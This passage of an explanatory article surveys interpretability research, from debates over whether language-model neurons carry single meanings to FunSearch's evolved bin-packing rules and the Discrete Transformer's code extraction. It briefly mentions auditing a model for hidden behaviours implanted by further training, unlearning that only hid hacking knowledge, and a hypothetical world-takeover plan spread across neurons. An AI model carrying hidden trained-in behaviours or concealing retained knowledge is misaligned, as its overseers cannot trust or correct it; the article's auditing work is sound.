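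His alternative is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

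Recursive generalisation explains why meanings share a neuron, but only after the fact. Someone who knew only that a neuron responds to "iy" could hardly have guessed that it also responds to "do it yourself", so a label meant to predict the neuron's activations has to list such offshoots. A determined reader may also find a common theme in almost anything. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, imagines a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwi fruit and insulin, and suggests that the theme is things manufactured in Italy. The example shows how a real theme could escape notice, but also how easily someone could invent one. A fair test would include having the same reader look for themes in random lists.

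### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI that labelled neurons automatically. In 2023 the team showed GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activations and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. A language model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the team compared the predictions with the real values. The team applied this method to GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons. By their most generous measure, they could explain about 1.7% of the neurons.

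Cammarata has gone back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judges that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. What counts as one main meaning matters more than the sampling error, which is only about four percentage points either way.

The 2023 figure came from a prediction test, which a neuron with one main meaning can still fail. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on two passages about the *Titanic*, 3 on 48 passages about other voyages, and 0 on 50 unrelated passages. The label "the *Titanic*" correctly identifies the two strongest activations. But predicting 10 for those two passages and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of only 0.63 with the real activations, because the label misses the weak ones. Cammarata describes a real *Titanic* neuron that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

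His figures for Qwen3-32B, a large open model from Alibaba, refer to "neuron poles". In models of this type, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a=\sigma(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

The first factor is a gate, which the function $\sigma$ keeps close to zero unless $g\cdot x$ is positive. The second factor can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed list of numbers, $w$, to the activations that later layers use. The sign of the activation $a$ determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of $w$, so the two signs, or poles, can have different meanings.

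Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so this remainder is 65,000 to 130,000 poles. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. The percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on whether, for example, the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing. The blogger thezvi, who considers the work important, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and measure different things. The 70% figure is for GPT-2 XL, the same model as the 1.7%, but it relies on a different standard.

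### Nanda's objections

One OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Nanda as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a "single meaning" too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

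Part of this dispute is about words. Cammarata would count a neuron's two or three meanings as a single group, since the network evidently treats them as similar. That may be true of the network, but an auditor who needs to know when the neuron will be active still has to learn each meaning.

Nanda's other objection is that labels for individual neurons can miss what the neurons do in combination. A neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks, and neither label would reveal this. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Cammarata answers that explaining one neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so the work gets easier as it proceeds. He says the hope that this might be most of what researchers need is highly speculative.

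Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. His figure is compatible with the 90%, because one can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together. The same report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

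Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, so evidence from outside the company carries extra weight. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Testing the labels

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. It groups the situations in which a neuron is active into "modes" according to the circuits involved. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes. The paper also tests written descriptions of neurons by using them to simulate a neuron's activations and to write new inputs for it, and it compares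 neurons with random directions in the network's activations. These tests are much better than asking whether a label sounds right, and the random directions help guard against themes that readers only imagine. But Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, so it is not an independent check of his essay.

Two weeks later, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, published more independent evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

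One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the Bible. In both cases it promotes the word "John", which the model uses to name the tool, John the Ripper, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like another cat-and-car neuron. Its automatic label describes only when the neuron is active and does not mention "John", so in heuristic terms it gives the condition but leaves out the action.

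In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on the kind of practical tasks where autoencoders had done badly. They selected neurons by their meanings, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

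The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined models from which developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods tested seemed only to hide the knowledge, and the neurons helped show how.

### Curves that no single part contains

Readable neurons may still be too small a unit for some concepts. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects evidence that networks often represent related things along curves, like the helix for numbers in GPT-J. Language models arrange the months in a loop. If January and July are at opposite points of a circle, the midpoint of the straight line between them is the centre, where there is no month. A quarter turn forward from January along the circle leads to April.

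Goodfire compared two ways of changing the activations of a network that predicts the next image of a car driving in a valley. The activations for the car's positions form a curve. Moving the activations along this curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly over the hills. Moving them in a straight line instead garbled the image or made the car jump to another place.

Autoencoders tend to break such curves into pieces. In one language model, Goodfire found a curve for words that roughly rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is near one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other end. Rebuilding the curve takes 23 autoencoder features. Their automatic labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and descriptions of triangle sides, and none mentions rhyme. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Bhalla, Geiger and colleagues (2026) compare the features to the blind men who each judge an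 elephant by one part of it.

Labels for neurons could have the same weakness. In arithmetic, for example, a label such as "the result ends in 5" can hide the fact that the neuron's activation follows a wave.

### From a label to a procedure

Suppose every label is right. The invented network below has neurons for V shapes, fur and headlights, and two output neurons that compute

$$\text{cat}=\max(0,\ \text{V}+\text{fur}-1),\qquad \text{car}=\max(0,\ \text{V}+\text{headlights}-1)$$

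| Picture | V | Fur | Headlights | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round-faced dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three labels alone are not enough to predict what the network does with a pool table, because that depends on the −1 in the formulas. Without it, the pool table would count as both a cat and a car. The procedure, "if there is a V shape and fur, answer cat", comes from the connections between the neurons. An essay that predates this debate, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions the similar assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

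Cammarata has moved in this direction himself. He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them as control flow, the part of a computer program that decides which instructions run next. In his view, a neuron matters for what it lets through and keeps out.

Another team has begun to trace such connections between the neurons of a language model without training an autoencoder. On a standard test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. The team also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It found small groups of neurons for the separate steps, including the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by altering their activations.

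That circuit could be written as a rule such as "if the text mentions Dallas, activate Texas; if Texas is active and the question asks for a capital, promote Austin". A second person could apply this rule and test it by switching off the neurons for Texas. To predict the answer for another city, they would also need the labels and connections of the neurons for that city and its state.

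## FunSearch and the Discrete Transformer: heuristics obtained as program code

Researchers who trace circuits work out a network's rules after training. Two other lines of research aim to obtain rules directly as program code. In one, a language model writes candidate programs and a separate program scores them, so the end product is code. In the other, researchers restrict a network's design before training so that they can convert it into a program afterward.

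### How FunSearch finds a program

Google DeepMind's FunSearch looks for short programs that solve a problem well. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it for bin packing, among other problems. The task is to put items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the version they studied, the program has to place each item before the next one arrives.

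People write two pieces of code in advance. The evaluator runs a program on sample problems and measures how few bins it needs. The skeleton takes each new item, scores every bin that has room for it, and puts the item in the bin with the highest score. FunSearch changes only the function that calculates these scores. It repeats four steps:

1. Take two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring good results and short code.
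2. Put both in a prompt, the worse one first, and have a language model write a third version.
3. Run the new version on the sample problems, and discard it if it fails or takes too long.
4. Otherwise, store it with its result.

FunSearch went through about a million versions in this way. It keeps them in separate groups so that one early success doesn't crowd out the others. Every four hours it empties the weaker half of the groups and restarts each with the best version from a surviving group. The evaluator weeds out bad programs, whereas Lenat had to remove Eurisko's bad heuristics by hand. The language model, Codey, received no extra training for the task. Romera-Paredes and his co-authors think Codey makes little use of the problem's context and mainly supplies varied programs, a few of which contain a good idea.

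### Four items in two bins

The search for a packing rule started from best fit, a classic heuristic that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. For bins with a capacity of 150 and items of 20 to 100, FunSearch evolved a function called c12, which Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined in detail. It scores each bin by the space that would remain after adding the item:

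| Space left | 0–2 | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 | 16–21 | 22 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If several bins have the highest score, c12 uses the first one. Suppose that items of 70, 60, 80 and 90 arrive in that order:

| Item | Best fit | Space left there | c12 | Space left there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | bin 1 | 80 | bin 1 | 80 |
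| 60 | bin 1 | 20 | bin 2 | 90 |
| 80 | bin 2 | 70 | bin 1 | 0 |
| 90 | bin 3 | 60 | bin 2 | 0 |

The rules differ at the second item. Best fit adds the 60 to the first bin and leaves a gap of 20, which only an item of exactly 20 could fill. The c12 rule scores that gap 0.98 and an empty bin 0.99, so it starts a second bin. The next two items then fill both bins.

If no items had arrived after the 60, best fit would have needed one bin and c12 would have needed two. Avoiding awkward gaps helps only if enough items follow. Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 did worse than best fit on average with fewer than 90 items, and about 2% better with 500.

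On four standard sets of packing problems, best fit used between 4.9% and 6.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's function used between 2.5% and 5.3% more. FunSearch evolved a separate function for problems whose item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a roughly bell-shaped curve. With 100,000 items, that function used 0.03% more bins than the minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

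An empty bin always scores 0.99, so c12 never leaves a gap between 8 and 21 units. Herrmann and Pallez can therefore describe nearly the whole function in words: if the item would leave at most 7 units in some bin, choose the tightest fit, and otherwise use the first bin that would have at least 22 left. In their test on 1,000 problems, this version used the same number of bins as c12 on 69% of them, and the difference was always less than two bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the general strategy of using the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight.

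### Code that people can run but not explain

The function for the Weibull problems, c14, is shorter than c12 but much harder to understand. For an item of size *s* and a bin with space *b*, it first calculates

$$f(s,b)=\frac{(b-c)^2}{s}+\frac{b^2}{s^2}+\frac{b^2}{s^3}$$

where *c* is the largest space left in any bin. It then makes this value negative unless the item fits the bin exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

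The last step has strange effects. Suppose an item of 40 arrives and three bins have 60, 90 and 100 units left, the last being empty:

| Order of the bins | Scores before the last step | Final scores | c14 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 100 | −42.3, −7.7, −6.4 | −42.3, 34.6, 1.3 | the bin with 90 left |
| 90, 60, 100 | −7.7, −42.3, −6.4 | −7.7, −34.6, 35.9 | the empty bin |

Swapping two bins in the list changes the decision, although the item and the space in every bin stay the same. Anyone can do this arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why the function packs so well.

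Herrmann and Pallez had to experiment to find out what c14 does. They compared its decisions, item by item, with those of worst fit, a rule that uses the emptiest bin. The two rules often agreed, but c14 tended to open a new bin when worst fit would have left less than about 20 units free in an existing one. Herrmann and Pallez therefore describe c14 as a rule that uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise uses the emptiest bin if more than 20 units would remain free, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and c14's behavior still differs noticeably from this description. They point out that they would have had to do the same work for a system whose code they couldn't see.

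c14's code is the program itself, so it describes the procedure perfectly, including every step and matching the program's output on every input. It would pass all five tests, even though it doesn't explain when the rule will work well or how to adapt it to bins of another size.

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule that does both, using two thresholds, *a* and *b*. If an item would leave at most *a* units free in some bin, the rule puts it in the bin where it fits most tightly. Otherwise, it uses a bin that would still have at least *b* units free, or opens a new one if there is none. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, the rule used 0.7% fewer bins than c12 on the kind of problem c12 was developed for. A variant with thresholds of 1 and 21 slightly outperformed c14. It is also clear why the rule works. When all items are larger than some minimum size, a gap smaller than that minimum can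 never be filled.

Finding good thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas a FunSearch run cost an estimated 800 to 1,400 dollars. The comparison is a little unfair to FunSearch, and Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing that a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs.

### A symmetry found in the code

Reading the code was more useful in a problem from pure mathematics. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three lie on a line, chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. FunSearch wrote a program for a related structure with 12 coordinates, and the result raised the proven minimum for the growth factor from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

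The researchers noticed that the program handled the coordinates in four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the structure unchanged. This pattern would have been much harder to see in a list of the points. They then restricted FunSearch to structures with this symmetry. The smaller search reached higher dimensions and raised the minimum to 2.2202.

FunSearch also found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. *QUBE* (2024), which presents a rival method, reports that the full experiment was too expensive to repeat that many times and that its own search did not match the result. But anyone can run the published program and check the 512 points.

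### Evolved rules on unfamiliar problems

FunSearch's evaluator for c12 used 20 packing problems of 120 items each, all with the same range of item sizes. The search would not have penalized a rule that failed on other sizes. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, therefore tested five evolved rules and five hand-made ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets.

Best fit ranked first overall and did best on all but two of the datasets. The rule c12 came second, though it was never the sole best performer on a dataset. c14 came last on every dataset, and its excess over the theoretical minimum was almost 20 times that of best fit. Yet on Weibull problems with 5,000 items, like those c14 evolved on, its excess was only 0.69%, compared with 4.14% for best fit. Adjusting the numbers in the evolved functions made little difference, so Sim and colleagues conclude that the rules themselves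 are too specialised.

A reader can predict how c12 will behave on some of these datasets from its code, without running it. In one dataset, each bin holds at least 500,000 units. An item will almost never leave a gap of 21 or less in a bin that large, so nearly every bin scores 0.99 and c12 takes the first in the list. This makes it effectively first fit, another classic heuristic, which uses the first bin with enough room. The similarity helps explain why c12 does reasonably well on unfamiliar problems. The behavior of c14 is harder to predict from its code.

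### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind followed FunSearch with AlphaEvolve in 2025, which also pairs a language model that proposes changes to programs with an evaluator that scores them. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search heuristics, programs that themselves search for a solution.

AlphaEvolve also produced a heuristic for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The heuristic is a simple function that rates how well each machine suits a job. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the function recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google measured this itself, and outsiders would need records of its jobs and machines to check the figure.

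DeepMind preferred the evolved scheduling function to a neural network partly because engineers can more easily understand, debug, predict and deploy code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had made a similar case for packing rules, writing that neural networks typically need special hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against their design requirements.

Other developers have since built open versions, such as OpenEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. Some newer systems give the language model a larger role, such as *AgenticEvolve* (2026), in which language-model agents design and run experiments during the search.

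An auditor can examine a scheduling or packing function without examining the model that proposed it. In c12, three conditions in a row all return 0.98. Nobody can say why Codey wrote them that way, but a reader can check that they never affect a decision. The auditor also needs to see the evaluator, because the search keeps functions that score well on it. The code of c12 does not show that it was selected on just one range of item sizes.

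### Networks that convert into programs

The Discrete Transformer is a network from which a computer can extract a program. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed it to avoid superposition. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its results to a shared list of activations, where they can mix. The Discrete Transformer stores each result as a separate number that later parts can read but not change. It has three further restrictions:

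- An attention head can only copy one number from one position in the sequence.
- Each group of neurons can read only a few stored numbers, usually two, and produces one new number.
- The output is a weighted sum of the stored numbers.

Training changes weights in small steps, so it can't abruptly switch a part from one input to another. Each part therefore starts by reading a mixture of all the available numbers, and training gradually shifts the mixture toward one number until only that one remains.

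A program then extracts the code in three steps. It first tests whether each attention head always copies from a fixed number of places back or copies the largest or smallest number nearby. Next, it records the inputs and outputs of each group of neurons and searches for a short formula that fits them. Finally, working back from the output, it drops numbers with very small weights and substitutes the formulas into one another until only the original inputs are left.

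### XOR as a formula

One of the tasks was XOR, applied to the current number *x* and the previous number *y* in a sequence of 0s and 1s. The extracted program, with rounded weights, first computes

$$v=3.57\,(x-0.41)(y-0.41)-0.61$$

and then the output

$$-0.56\,v+0.17\,x+0.17\,y$$

(In the original code, two heads copy *y*, with weights of 0.07 and 0.10.) Multiplying this out gives very nearly *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which matches XOR in all four cases:

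| *x*, *y* | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the extracted program | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

The small XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied could be interpreted in tens of thousands of ways. The Discrete Transformer leaves far less ambiguity about what each part does, because its design fixes what each part can read and produce. But the formula for *v*, *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, is still only one of several that fit. On inputs of 0 and 1, (*x* − *y*)² and |*x* − *y*| give exactly the same answers. If both inputs are 0.5, however, these two give 0 and the formula for *v* gives 0.5. The group of neurons doesn't contain a multiplication, so the formula is a surrogate for what the neurons compute. Inserting values such as 0.5 would show how closely the neurons follow it on inputs other than 0 and 1.

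### What the Discrete Transformer solved

Zhang, Bi and colleagues tried 24 tasks with whole numbers. The extracted programs were always right on 20 of them, including adding modulo 3, finding the larger of two numbers, and predicting the motion of a weight on a spring. They were right 99% of the time on binary addition and 98% of the time on checking brackets. They failed on division by 3 (67% right) and on the motion of a particle in a magnetic field (2% right). The programs also made small errors on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

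The choice of tasks favoured the method. The researchers left out tasks whose rule can't be written as a fixed formula with common operations, such as recognising palindromes. Most of the networks had one or two layers, and the sequences were ten numbers long. A small network failed to apply XOR to three numbers in a row under the method's limit of two inputs per group of neurons, but succeeded when the limit was raised to three.

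The design affects which program comes out. To find the larger of *x* and *y*, the network normally computes *y* plus the positive part of *x* − *y*. When the researchers removed all the groups of neurons, an attention head learned to pick out the larger number instead. For the spring, the usual program calculates each position from the previous two:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t$$

When the researchers hid those two positions, the network learned a different formula:

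$$y_t=-y_{t-3}+x_t+x_{t-1}$$

The formulas are equivalent, as substituting the formula for $y_{t-1}$ into the first one shows. Two teams could therefore extract different programs for the same task and each be right about its own network.

Redundant components make the extracted program longer. A four-layer network produced 78 lines of code for adding two numbers because several heads had learned to copy the same number. Penalizing large output weights cut the program to 22 lines with hardly any loss of accuracy.

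### Sparse weights and a known starting point

OpenAI tried a looser restriction in November 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a given task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the part that remained for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

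The circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Unlike the Discrete Transformer, these models work with real text, but people still have to interpret each circuit.

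A third approach is to start with a known algorithm. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, built a network for classifying textures whose starting weights carry out a procedure called the scattering transform. The procedure applies filters that respond to detail of a particular size and direction, takes the absolute values, and may repeat both steps on the result. It then averages the values over an area of the image. The description of this network is therefore exact before training.

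Training then adapts the network to real images but limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. A smaller limit also lowers the mathematical bound on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The bound grows in proportion to the limit and shrinks with the square root of the number of training images, so four times as many images halve it.

The designers claim only that the trained network "roughly retains" its original interpretation. Small changes to many weights could still alter some answers, and the scattering transform would not explain those changes. An examiner could count how often the answers differ by running the network on the same images before and after training.

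### Asking a language model to read the weights

Researchers might not need specially designed networks if language models could read a procedure directly from a network's weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts a report by Takehi and colleagues that GPT-6 Astra had done something similar. According to the report, the model named the game that a small network was trained to play, and repaired a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights.

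Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. He gave the model every weight as text, but no tools or class names, and asked what the network had been trained on. In later runs he asked what the images showed and what each output meant.

Claude was good at local calculations. It used a running average stored with the weights to work out that one network had stopped training after three updates. The average starts at 1 and keeps 0.9 of its old value at each update, so after three updates about 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains.

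Claude was much less reliable about what the networks do. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of photographs, has ten classes in a standard order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the rest. Claude recognised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude grouped these four together correctly but named them according to the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong, mistaking the car and truck outputs for deer and horses.

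Claude also mistook a satellite-image classifier, which was more than 99% accurate, for a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but it said the output stood for "frog" when it stood for trees.

Most of these results come from single runs, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. Ahmed didn't ask Claude to compute a network's output for an image, which would test more directly whether it can follow the procedure. Models with special training and tools may do much better. Ahmed cites Weight Oracles, which uses ordinary code for some of the calculations and reportedly simulates small transformers with up to 99% accuracy.

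### What each route gives up

Program search needs a task that a computer can score quickly, with a score that reflects small improvements. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say theorem proving doesn't qualify, because it is unclear how to score a partly successful proof. A successful search produces code that runs on ordinary computers and gives the same answer every time. But the search favors good results and short code over rules that make sense, so the user may get something hard to interpret, such as c12 or c14.

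Restricted networks can learn from examples as other neural networks do, and their designers know in advance what kind of step each part can take. But they lose much of the ability that makes neural networks attractive. The Discrete Transformer's programs are exact on many small tasks, but nobody has extracted such a program from a network that writes English or recognises faces.

Neither route explains a network already in use. A bank could replace its credit model with an evolved program or a Discrete Transformer, and an auditor could examine the replacement. The bank could also train a Discrete Transformer to imitate the old model and extract a program from the imitation, but that program would be only a surrogate for the old model.
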